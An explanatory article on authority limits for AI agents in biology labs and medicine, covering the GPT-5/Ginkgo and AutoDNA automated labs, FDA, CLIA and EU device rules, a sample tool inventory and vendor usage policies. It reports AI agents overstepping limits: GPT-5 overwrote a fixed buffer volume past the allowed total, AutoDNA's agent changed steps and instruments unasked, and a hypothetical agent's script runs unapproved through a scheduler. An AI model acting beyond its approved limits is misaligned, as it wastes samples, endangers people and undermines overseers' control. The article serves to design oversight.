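# Authority limits and research-only restrictions for AI agents in biology

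## What an authority boundary is and why biology agents need one

An authority boundary defines which actions an artificial intelligence (AI) agent may take and who may change those limits. The subject has become practical in biology because agents no longer only produce text. An agent that searches papers and analyses data can also run laboratory robots, order DNA or write to a patient's record if somebody connects it to the right systems. A research-only restriction is an authority boundary that keeps an agent and its outputs out of patient care and, in its strict form, out of physical experiments.

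Software that chooses its own experiments is older than today's language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* begins its history with Adam, a "robot scientist" first described in 2004, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own equipment. Its 2015 successor, Eve, screened compounds for new drugs. Each worked on one kind of problem. Newer systems accept a request in ordinary language and write the procedure themselves, so their builders can no longer list in advance everything the systems might do.

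### How text becomes an action

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to its input. It cannot carry out actions on its own. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling software tools. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request for an operation with specific settings. A separate program, the harness, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next request. The harness also stores the logs and defines the permissions.

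*Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as a system that changes its next step in response to intermediate results while staying within a "defined objective and permission boundary". In a conventional pipeline, by contrast, researchers fix the sequence of steps beforehand, and an AI assistant usually waits for its user to direct the next step.

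AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns typed requests into physical experiments. The preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user requesting a test that detects particular DNA sequences. A planning agent writes three steps: mix the reagents, incubate them, and measure the fluorescence. Another agent turns the steps into code. It controls a thermal cycler, a machine that holds tubes at chosen temperatures, through two operations, one that sets the temperature and one that starts the run. The agent writes a line of code setting the temperature to 39 degrees, other software executes it, and the machine heats up.

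Wu and colleagues also tried the same task without these descriptions of the instruments. The agent then produced only abstract pseudocode that no machine could carry out. Whoever decides which operations to expose to an agent therefore largely decides what its text can make the instruments do. The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* covers a similar arrangement at another laboratory, where agents read the status of instruments and operate them through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for connecting language models to tools.

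### Clinical, experimental and autonomous actions

A clinical action affects the diagnosis, treatment or record of an identifiable patient, such as entering a new drug dose in a patient's chart. An experimental action starts, changes or supplies a physical experiment, such as sending a job to a liquid-handling robot or ordering materials. An autonomous action takes effect without a person having approved either the action or limits that cover it, such as when an agent buys a reagent that is not on its approved list.

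The first two terms describe what an act touches, and "autonomous" describes how it came about, so the categories overlap. A robot run that a scientist has approved is experimental but not autonomous. The unapproved purchase is both. An act can also be clinical and experimental at once. In the AutoDNA test the user asked for any sample with a fluorescence above 3,000 to count as positive, and the system reported five positive samples. Had the tubes held swabs from named patients, with the result going to their doctors, the same report would have been part of a diagnosis, without a single change to the code. (Whether the law would treat it as clinical is a separate matter, with tests of its own.)

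Companies often use the word "autonomous" more loosely. Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, writes in *What is an autonomous lab?* that the shift to autonomy comes when scientists can program a laboratory with their scientific intent instead of low-level commands such as moving a pipette tip. Such a laboratory could run for months without taking a single autonomous action in the stricter sense, if somebody had approved the limits.

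### Ability, willingness and authority

Discussions of AI in biology tend to conflate what a model can do, what it is willing to do and what it is authorised to do. Capability is the skill and knowledge to do a task, such as designing a mixture that makes protein. Willingness is whether the model complies with a request or refuses it, which depends largely on how its developer trained it. Authority comes from the people responsible for the work, who decide which actions the agent may take.

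A research-only restriction limits what a model is authorized to do, but doesn't change what it knows or which questions it will answer. A model may know how to adjust an insulin dose and answer every question about it, yet have no permission to access a patient's chart. It is more worrying when a model that reliably refuses dangerous questions has the passwords to a robot and a purchasing account, because its refusals give no protection when a harmful or merely stupid order looks routine.

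Ahn argues that an agent's risk depends more on what it is allowed to do than on whether it contains a language model. On this view, an agent that picks among approved clinical calculators poses a different risk from one that writes orders or messages patients, and an agent that proposes the next experimental condition poses a different risk from one that may buy reagents and operate equipment. All four agents could use the same model. Skill matters, since nobody should give authority to a system that performs badly, but a good test score or a better model is not enough to justify giving an agent more authority.

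### Two laboratories and where they drew the line

In February 2026 Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI, the developer of the GPT-5 language model, published an experiment on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and extract from broken-up cells instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the goal of lowering the cost per gram of one fluorescent test protein. GPT-5 wrote recipes for plates of 384 small wells, Ginkgo's robots in Boston mixed and incubated them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next batch. In six months the team ran more than 580 plates and tested about 36,000 different mixtures. The cheapest mixture made protein at $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the best earlier result of $698, and the yield rose by 27 percent.

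People did much of this work. They set the goal, and Ginkgo staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared the cell extract and loaded the reagents. When GPT-5's notes proposed new ingredients, staff asked it to rank them, bought those available for sale and added them to the permitted list. After the third round, staff improved the DNA template and the extract at the same time as they gave the model web access and the paper describing the previous record, so the large gain that followed cannot be credited to GPT-5 alone. The $422 figure comes from 2-millilitre tubes, which staff tested by hand. The same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein in the robots' 384-well plates. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also warned against crediting AI with all of the gains. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states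 that protocol improvements and reagent handling required human oversight, and that the result covers one protein in one system.

GPT-5 described each plate in a data file instead of commanding the robots directly. Ordinary validation software then checked the description against fixed rules on the plate's layout, its controls, the number of repeats, the reagents in stock and the permitted volumes. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. In the first three rounds, a second language model scored the valid designs to decide which ones to run. In the next two the team chose at random, and in the last it used a rubric written by human experts. Smith and colleagues also chose not to let GPT-5 write robot protocols, so that it would work on the biology instead of debugging. That choice limited GPT-5's authority and is little evidence of whether it could have written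 them.

The team had therefore approved a range of experiments, and any plate inside that range was an experimental action but not an autonomous one. One plate fell outside it. Its design overwrote the fixed 2-microlitre volume of a base buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total exceeded the 20 microlitres that the specification allowed. The validation software missed the error, and the team found it only after the run, then tightened the rule. Joy Jiao of OpenAI recalled, in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, that GPT-5, once it had new reagents, "tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could". A unit-conversion error in a second plate left only glucose and ribose in every well. Two faulty plates among the 480 that GPT-5 designed in the six rounds is a low rate, and they only wasted some material, but the first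 shows that software can fail to enforce a limit set in the specification.

AutoDNA gives its agents more freedom. They search the literature, choose reagents, write the procedure and the code that controls the instruments, and revise the plan when results are poor. In the preprint's most demanding demonstration, a user asked the system to store a 46-byte sentence by Stephen Hawking as DNA and later read it back. The agents divided the sentence among 78 short strands and had the instruments synthesise, store and sequence them. The cycle took 162.9 hours and 9,365 hardware steps on 25 instruments, and the system recovered the sentence correctly. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026, and a full cycle has since grown to 11,382 operations, according to 江 (2026), *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a report for China Science Daily.

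During the preprint's run, people only replenished the reagents. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, also lists consumables and machine maintenance as human tasks, and notes that the system worked on specific experiments with equipment that people had prepared. The researchers had also saved a DNA synthesis procedure from earlier experiments, which the agents retrieved for the writing step.

In the preprint, the agent that wrote the code for the DNA test added a command to close the tubes before incubation, which no one had asked for. In another run, a heater was busy, so the agent moved the reaction to a thermal cycler. Both changes were sensible, but they show that a laboratory can permit a named procedure without knowing exactly which machines the agent will use. Limits on such an agent therefore have to cover the instruments and materials within its reach as well as the steps people expect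 it to take. Language-model agents perform some of AutoDNA's checks; one enforces the limits on reagents, and the agent that writes the control code also checks it. The validation software at Ginkgo was separate from the model, which makes its rules easier to inspect. The builders in both laboratories describe their checks mainly as a way to make sure that a run is feasible, but a feasible run may still be unauthorised or forbidden.

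### What loose and tight limits cost

In medicine, a loose limit can harm patients. Ahn reports that Ferber and colleagues tested an oncology agent on 20 fictional cases of gastrointestinal cancer. Of its 245 scored responses, 223 were clinically correct and six were potentially harmful. An oncologist who reviews the agent's drafts can catch bad suggestions, but they might reach a patient if the agent could write treatment orders directly. The comparison model in that study was GPT-4, now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. Fictional cases also do not show what happens on a ward. Ahn concludes that the evidence so far supports constrained decision support under human oversight, but not autonomous clinical action.

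The most common loss in the laboratory is probably waste, including work wasted because someone believed a wrong result. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes new materials, reported in 2023 that it had autonomously synthesised dozens of them within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that outside researchers raised questions and a correction followed. In biology, an experiment can also be hazardous. In Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, worries about people with little or no scientific training running experiments with questionable goals. Wu and colleagues describe serving non-experts as an aim of AutoDNA. If that succeeds, the person making the request may be unable to recognise a dangerous procedure, so their approval would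 offer very little protection.

It also becomes harder to tell who is responsible. AutoDNA passes a request through six specialised agents, and Ahn lists hidden intermediate messages and confusion over authority among the weaknesses of such designs. Ahn argues that clinicians and investigators should remain accountable. That is hard to do unless someone can establish which person approved what.

Tight limits also have drawbacks, mainly lost time. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo who co-wrote the protein study, told the same radio programme that she now spends longer designing experiments because robots can carry them out overnight. A rule requiring a person to be present for every step would prevent unattended overnight runs. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had set the earlier cost record, sees such systems as one way to get lifesaving medicines to patients sooner. Delaying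 those medicines also harms people, though they are harder to identify.

How much a limit slows the work depends on what a person has to approve. Under a strict research-only restriction, GPT-5 could have designed its plates, but staff would have had to submit them. The loop used about three plates a day on average, so a scientist could have looked at each one. AutoDNA's cycle averaged more than 57 hardware steps an hour, day and night, for almost a week. No one can review steps carefully at that rate, and people required to do so would soon approve them without reading. For such work, people can instead set campaign limits, approving the objective, method, samples and budget once for a whole series of experiments and requiring the agent to stop and ask before it goes beyond them.

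## Sorting an agent's actions into research, clinical and experimental

Before anyone can limit an agent, someone has to find out what it can do, which is often more than its builders expect. For example, one colleague gives the agent a mailbox for a single project, another connects a shared drive, and nobody removes either. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, notes that many hospitals use note-taking assistants and inbox tools without classing them as agents. It recommends listing every tool that routes, submits, updates or schedules anything without a person approving each action, along with the access each tool currently has, and a biology laboratory can make the same kind of list.

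### Making the inventory

The inventory covers tools, credentials and output channels. A tool is any operation the harness will carry out for the agent. A credential is any account, password or access key the agent's software can use, including a key left in a configuration file. An output channel is any place where the agent's text or files end up, such as a chat window, a shared folder or an electronic notebook. The search box of an outside database is also an output channel, since a query carries information out of the laboratory.

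Next to each entry, the team writes the largest effect it could have before a person makes a decision. For a queue of robot jobs, that effect is the robot starting and using up samples, and for a report, it is somebody reading it. The team should also note whether anyone could undo the effect. The handbook gives the example of an agent that files requests with health insurers, where a mistake is already in another organisation's system by the time anyone notices it. A DNA order has the same problem. Ahn also asks what an agent can remember, which is easy to overlook. An agent that read a patient's record in March may still hold notes on it in June, after the team has withdrawn its access.

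The team then classifies each effect as clinical, experimental or both. Effects that are neither count as research. When an effect's class depends on the tool's settings or the recipient, the team can split the tool into narrower ones or give the whole tool the most serious class that any of its effects could have.

Tool names are a poor guide to which category an action belongs in. ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their links to disease, accepts submissions as well as searches. A tool called "query ClinVar" that runs under an account with submission rights could add a claim about a variant to records that doctors elsewhere consult. The team would have to class it as more than a search tool or give it a read-only account.

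General tools have no fixed effect. A shell, a program that runs typed commands, can do whatever the computer and its stored credentials allow. If a lab robot's control software accepts commands over the local network, an agent with a shell can start the robot, and removing the "submit run" tool from the agent's menu doesn't prevent this. An email can likewise order reagents from a supplier, tell a technician to start work, or send a result to a doctor.

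### When research software becomes a medical device

Legal categories depend mostly on purpose rather than effect, so the team also has to check its inventory against legal tests. In the United States, software is a medical device if the people responsible for it intend it for diagnosing, treating, preventing, curing or mitigating disease. A program that compares genomes to learn how a disease works does not meet this definition, but it would if its developer offered it to doctors for choosing a patient's drug.

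Congress has excluded some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document of 29 January from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but it shows what FDA means to regulate. A software function has to meet all four of these criteria to stay outside the definition of a device:

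1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

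Genomics software tends to fail the first criterion because FDA counts genetic sequences as patterns, along with variant call format (VCF) files, which list the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference. Two of FDA's examples could involve the same patient, mutation and drug, but FDA treats them differently. In the first, a doctor enters the mutation found by an FDA-authorised lung cancer test, and the software lists the approved drugs that go with that test. That function can stay outside device regulation. In the second, the software reads a patient's VCF file and recommends approved treatments from it, which makes it a device.

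Software that fails a criterion loses the exclusion, but it still needs a medical purpose before it counts as a device. Ordinary research on a cohort, such as analysing VCF files to study a disease, therefore does not become regulated just because it involves sequences. It is much harder to argue that an agent is only doing research if it goes on to recommend treatment for one of the participants.

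The other criteria matter when an agent's audience or timing changes. Software that advises patients or their carers instead of professionals fails the third. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because the user has too little time to check it. FDA links this to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions. It also recommends that developers describe in plain language how their algorithm works, what data it uses and how they validated it. Such a description would be difficult to write for an agent that chooses a different sequence of steps on each run.

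FDA loosened one point of its guidance on clinical decision support software this year. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that critics of the 2022 version thought its conditions went beyond the statute. FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This change does little for a genomics agent. In one of FDA's examples, a tool that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test is outside the focus of FDA's oversight, but it comes back into focus if it also uses genetic variants without established relevance to the prediction.

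### Why a disclaimer does not settle intended use

Under US law, a "for research only" label does not settle a tool's intended use, though developers often act as if it does. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (title 21, section 801.4) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. Evidence of that intent includes their statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it. Their knowledge that people use the product for an unlabelled purpose can also be evidence. That knowledge alone is not enough to establish intent if the device is authorised or exempt, but a research agent that FDA has neither authorised nor exempted cannot rely on this protection. Intended use can also change later, when a distributor supplies the product for a new purpose.

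"Research use only" has a narrower legal meaning than most people who use the phrase assume. It comes from section 809.10(c) of the same title, which covers in vitro diagnostic products: reagents, instruments and systems for examining samples from the human body. According to FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Device Labeling Requirements*, a product in the laboratory research phase is exempt from the usual labelling rules if nobody represents it as a diagnostic and it prominently bears the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." The rule can apply to software that is a diagnostic product or part of one, but it gives no general exemption to AI tools.

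The research-use-only label can be wrong even on products within its scope. FDA states in *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013) that the label alone does not exempt a product. The agency looks at all the circumstances, including instructions for clinical interpretation, sales calls to clinical laboratories that do no research, and help with validating a test for patients. It also considers whether users have signed a promise to do only research, but such a promise does not relieve the manufacturer of responsibility. Instructions on mixing proportions and incubation times are compatible with the label, but a discussion of clinical significance suggests a clinical purpose.

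FDA wrote that guidance with test kits in mind, but its reasoning applies fairly well to an agent. If an agent prints "research only" on a page that also recommends a drug for participant 417, the recommendation is evidence against the disclaimer. A disclaimer still helps to warn readers, but it supports a claim about intended use only if the tool's design, access and actual recipients are consistent with it.

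### Results about groups and results about patients

A separate US law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), covers laboratory testing whatever the software's status. It requires a certificate for any facility that tests human samples for health purposes. eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* includes any examination of materials from the human body that provides information for diagnosis, prevention or treatment, or for assessing someone's health. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the programme, applies this definition to a facility that performs even one such test.

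Section 493.3 of title 42 exempts research laboratories that examine human samples but "do not report patient specific results" for use in diagnosing, preventing or treating disease or in judging an individual's health (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 42. Public Health § 42.493.3 Applicability*). *Research Testing and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Regulations* (2014), an explanatory note, illustrates the difference with two examples. "10 out of 30 participants were positive for gene X" describes a group, while "Participant A was positive for gene X" is patient-specific, even though it contains no name.

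Official summaries differ on the scope of the exception. *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments*, from the US public health agency CDC, limits it to results that nobody uses for diagnosis or treatment decisions. CMS's *CLIA Program and Medicare Laboratory Services* (2020) states that CLIA regulates research testing when the laboratory returns patient-specific results. Under the 2014 note, which falls between the two, CLIA is presumed to apply if such results leave the laboratory and someone could use them in care. A team that wants a rule it can apply without a lawyer should therefore keep all results about individuals within the project.

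The status of an agent that only interprets sequence data and never touches a sample is less clear. The law refers to "materials derived from the human body". A workgroup report from CLIAC (2024), the committee that advises the government on these rules, suggested returning to a 2019 recommendation that "materials" should include all data derived from a patient's specimen, including genetic sequences. It also suggested treating interpretation at another site as part of the test system. These are only recommendations, but they indicate that the present text leaves room for doubt. A research group would therefore be unwise to base its agent's limits on the argument that data are not materials.

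### The European rules

Whether the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) applies also depends on a product's intended purpose, as given in the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material, statements and clinical evaluation. This test relies more on the manufacturer's own words than the US rule does, but a sales page about choosing treatments counts as well as the label. Software that processes data from human samples usually falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (2017/746), which excludes research-use-only products unless their manufacturer specifically intends them for diagnostic examination.

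EU and US rules can classify the same function differently. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case involving the French trade body Snitem, that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. The court applied the older directive, but the ruling still guides practice. The FDA lists drug interaction alerts for professionals among the functions that can fall outside its definition of a medical device. A team with users in both the EU and the US therefore has to classify each function under both sets of rules.

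Article 2 of the EU's AI Act contains two research exemptions. The first covers AI systems and models, including their output, developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that also answers questions from a hospital ward does not qualify, and neither does a commercial language model, since its developer built it for general use. It is debatable whether a research agent built on such a model qualifies. The second exemption covers research, testing and development on AI before it reaches the market or enters service, but excludes tests in real-world conditions. Neither exemption overrides the device regulations or data protection law.

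### Approvals that only people can hold

Some physical work needs permission from an institution as well as from the scientist in charge. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long required institutions to maintain a biosafety committee if it funds their genetic engineering research. Some experiments need the committee's approval before they begin, while for others the investigator only has to notify the committee at the start. Many routine experiments are exempt, including most in which the DNA never enters a cell or virus. An animal care committee reviews work with vertebrate animals.

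An institutional review board, or ethics board, reviews research on people. Under the main US rules, this includes studies that use identifiable private information or samples, even if no researcher meets a participant. Research on a de-identified cohort often falls outside these rules if the investigators cannot readily identify the participants. Ethics approval does not settle whether CLIA applies, because according to the 2014 note, these boards have no authority to decide that.

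These committees approve a described piece of work under a named investigator, who is responsible for it. An agent cannot be that investigator because it can't complete safety training or sign an agreement that binds it, and no institution can discipline it. This is clearest for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, where US rules require a government security check on each individual with access.

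An agent can look up an approval number and attach it to a job, but that doesn't show that the approval covers the job. AutoDNA's agent moved a reaction to another machine when a heater was busy, which was harmless. If an agent replaced one bacterial strain with another as a similar workaround, the experiment might no longer match what the committee approved, and a person would have to notice the mismatch.

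### A genomics agent with ten tools

Suppose a university group studies inherited heart muscle disease in 2,000 volunteers. The hospital that recruited them has replaced their names with codes and keeps the key that links each code to a person. The group wants an agent to find candidate variants and suggest experiments, and the agent's developer has offered ten tools. The group decides on a strict research-only restriction, with the following result.

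| Tool | Largest effect before a person decides | Class | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search papers and public databases | A query leaves the laboratory | Research | Permit, because a read-only account changes nothing outside |
| Read the de-identified cohort | The agent sees genetic data without names | Research | Permit, because the project needs these data and the hospital keeps the key |
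| Run code | Anything the computer can reach | Research, if isolated | Permit on a machine with no network and no credentials beyond reading the cohort |
| Write a report | Project members read it | Research | Permit for group results in the project folder |
| Draft a protocol | A scientist reads a proposal | Research | Permit in a folder that no instrument software reads |
| Send email | Depends on the recipient | Any of the three | Restrict to project members, because outsiders could treat a patient or ship materials |
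| Submit a liquid-handler run | The robot starts and uses up samples | Experimental | Refuse, because a scientist must start each run |
| Order DNA | A supplier makes and ships it | Experimental | Refuse, because an order supplies an experiment and spends money |
| Read an identifiable patient record | The agent can repeat private details in any output | Research, but with a path to clinical use | Refuse, because the project doesn't need names |
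| Write to that record | A doctor acts on the entry | Clinical | Refuse, because it could change a patient's care |

Running code is the least secure of the permitted tools. It counts as research only because of where the group runs it. On an ordinary workstation with the laboratory's passwords, the same tool would belong in every class in the table.

Reading an identifiable record is hard to classify because reading alone changes nobody's diagnosis, treatment or record. The authorisation table in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* does not require a person to approve each read, provided that the agent has its own identity and limited access. That makes sense for a tool that helps care for the patient, but this agent has no such task. If it has names in its memory, every report it writes could become a result about a patient.

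The group also has to consider the tools in combination. Searching public databases and reading the cohort are each harmless alone, but an agent that can do both could paste a participant's full set of rare variants into an outside search, and rare variants can help identify a person. So the group allows searches for genes and variants, but never for a participant's whole row of data. It also checks the developer's terms of use, which may forbid something the table permits.

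### Three hard cases

One member of the group is a cardiologist who treats some of the volunteers. The agent sends the group a report stating that participant 417 carries a variant that probably causes the disease. The cardiologist recognises the case and changes the patient's medication, so a research result has entered patient care without a certified test. The agent used a permitted tool and emailed only project members, but that restriction didn't prevent this because the cardiologist is also the patient's doctor. The report should have contained only group-level results, as the table required.

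The finding might still save that patient's life, so the group cannot simply suppress it. It would be better for the agent to tell the lead investigator privately that an individual result needs attention. The investigator then follows the ethics board's approved plan for returning results, a CLIA-certified laboratory repeats the test, and the cardiologist acts on the repeat result. A single lapse would be weak evidence that the group intended the agent for clinical use. If the group kept sending the reports knowing that the cardiologist did this every month, a disclaimer would help little.

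In the second case, a technician prints a draft protocol and carries out every step without reading ahead. Formally, the agent only made a suggestion and a person started the experiment, but nobody judged whether the protocol should be run. If drafts regularly go from the agent to the bench without review, the group should class drafting as an experimental action. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that someone who has approved 200 recommendations without incident will review the next one less carefully, so a good record makes this failure more likely. The group can keep drafting in the research class by having a scientist other than the technician approve each protocol, with the quantities, hazards and changes from the last version listed at the top. Similarly, the fourth statutory criterion for decision support software is that a health professional can check the basis of a recommendation,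 and FDA's interpretation adds that the professional needs enough time to do so.

In the third case, the agent has no tool for submitting robot runs. It writes a script and saves it to a shared folder. A scheduler, a program that starts waiting jobs, checks that folder every few minutes, finds the script and runs it overnight. Saving the file was an experimental action, and also an autonomous one, because no one had approved the run or any limits that covered it. The team could not tell this from the entry "save files" in an inventory, so it has to trace each output to whatever reads it next, including other software, and check what happens then. Saving a spreadsheet that the purchasing system imports every evening can place an order in the same way. The simplest remedy is to give the agent a folder that no other program reads and have a scientist move approved scripts to the scheduler's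 folder. The team also has to tell whoever manages the scheduler that an agent writes to the new folder, because that person could later add the folder to the scheduler's list without realizing this.

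## Limits already set by model developers and laboratory services

After sorting its agent's tools, a group still has to check the conditions set by the companies that supply the model, the software and the laboratory time, since some of these may rule out actions the group would have allowed. The simplest way to find them is to follow a request from the language model to the biological software that the agent calls, then to the platform that runs the agent, and finally to the laboratory service that does the experiment. Permission at one step does not carry over to the next. A laboratory can refuse a job that the model developer allows, and a licence that forbids commercial use still applies even if the platform allows such use.

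These limits also work in different ways. A contract term is a promise by the customer. A trained refusal is a tendency the developer builds into the model to decline certain requests, and unusual wording can sometimes defeat it. An account restriction controls who can log in and which features they can use. A software block stops a request regardless of what the user or the model has decided.

### What the usage policies require in medicine

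OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Customers also may not automate high-stakes medical actions without human review, or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. The policies do not define appropriate involvement. Having a doctor read every recommendation would presumably be enough, but it is less clear whether a doctor's approval of the software's design a year earlier would be.

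The previous version, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, forbade the "provision of tailored advice" of this kind. The new wording is aimed at people who make tools for others, so it fits a hospital's software team better than a patient typing a question. A separate clause in OpenAI's terms of use is stricter and forbids using output about a person to make medical decisions about them. Read literally, it forbids this even with the professional review that the usage policies allow. A hospital should therefore check which of OpenAI's agreements covers its account before relying on either.

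Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. It covers recommendations about diagnosis, starting or adjusting a treatment, or interpreting someone's test results to diagnose them. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it, and that person remains responsible. The patient must be told that AI was involved. An earlier update applied Anthropic's high-risk requirements only to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current text applies to anyone who uses the products for such a recommendation, so companies that relied on the old exemption have reason to reread the policy.

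Anthropic's policy exempts internal research and analysis that are not the recommendation eventually delivered. Most of the genomics agent's work would qualify, but its report that participant 417 probably carries a disease-causing variant arguably would not. The cardiologist who read that report is a qualified reviewer, however, so if the cardiologist weighed the finding properly and told the patient about the AI, changing the medication could comply with the policy while still resting on an uncertified test. The policy states that it does not replace the law. It also allows clinical use under supervision, so it is not a research-only restriction.

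Anthropic has a second set of requirements for equipment that could injure people and acts on the model's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the connection to the model fails, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce limits on variables such as temperature, force and dose.

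These requirements exempt automation that handles non-hazardous materials inside enclosed instruments. They also exempt commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment executes them. AutoDNA's DNA test, which ran in a closed machine, would probably fall under the first exemption if its reagents were non-hazardous. An agent could then run such a test all night without approval and use up an irreplaceable sample. Anthropic's rule is meant to prevent injuries, so a laboratory that also wants to protect its samples needs a stricter one.

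### What vetted access opens and keeps closed

Developers restrict some legitimate biology because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon, but their programmes for vetted users relax those restrictions. OpenAI's main offering for these users is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) sets three conditions for access: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, adequate governance and safety oversight, and secure control over who uses the model. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September.

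OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains how the safeguards differ from those on the ordinary model. OpenAI trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, while still training it to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help with biological weapons. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that can block unsafe output in real time. Instead, it vets customers, looks for misuse afterwards and can withdraw access. Customers must give access only to staff with a legitimate need and remove it when the need ends.

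The next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, shows how much a model's willingness to answer can change while its ability stays the same. It uses the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, as OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which reports on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent of a set of questions about biological risk, compared with 29.2 percent for Astra and 1.8 percent for the earlier version 5.5.

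Infobae also reports that customers must have qualified people review the model's results before using them for experiments, publications or other important decisions. This is closer to a strict research-only restriction than anything in the general usage policies, but it is still a contract term, and the customer has to set up the review.

OpenAI controls access more firmly. Its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits the model to internal work by authorised staff and rules out products for outside customers. For large organisations, the newest version is off by default during an initial two-week preview for administrators. According to the page, a user who has one role with the model switched off and another with it switched on still gets access. An administrator who turns it off for students might therefore miss a student whose project group still has it.

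The internal-use rule does not keep the model out of patient care, because a hospital's doctors are among its authorised staff. The same service supports the contracts that American hospitals need before a supplier may handle patient data. These contracts cover privacy and do not give permission to treat patients.

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available, but that its safeguards send queries about life sciences research and development to the company's Opus models. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some safeguards loosened and the rest left in place. Vetted biologists can use it through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Only US organisations have access so far, and Anthropic says other biology and chemistry researchers remain limited to Opus-class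 models for now. An agent built on Fable may therefore get some of its answers from a model that its team did not choose or test.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a separate scheme, gives selected institutions fuller answers in areas with both beneficial and harmful uses, but the ordinary usage policies still apply. A group could get detailed help with a virus protocol through the program and still lack its biosafety committee's approval to carry it out.

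### Terms that come with biological software

An agent usually calls specialised models as well, and their terms of use bind the user even when the agent makes the call. Google DeepMind launched AlphaFold Server, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, in 2024 for non-commercial research and excluded clinical use. It made AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of genetic variants, available on similar terms in 2025, stating that it had not designed or validated the model for direct clinical purposes. By contrast, Google released MedGemma, a family of medical text and image models, in 2025 as a starting point for health products. Developers must adapt and validate it for their own use before its output can inform a patient's care.

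AlphaGenome's terms matter most to the heart muscle group, because the model's predictions could easily end up in a report about one participant. If the agent combines them with findings from other databases in a single paragraph, readers can't tell which terms apply to which sentence, so the agent should label each result with the model it came from. Developers also revise their terms, often when a product leaves its trial phase, so the group should keep a dated copy of the version it accepted. MedGemma's developer would find it especially hard to notice a breach, since anyone can download the model and run it on a private computer.

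### What agent platforms enforce by default

Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* describes Claude Science, an application for scientific analysis that runs on the customer's own machines, searches more than 60 databases, and writes and submits computing jobs. An administrator has to switch it on under most plans for organisations. It is on by default under the discounted plan for academic and nonprofit scientists, so a small university laboratory may have it running before anyone has thought about limits. Enterprise administrators can also control its connectors, remote computing and memory.

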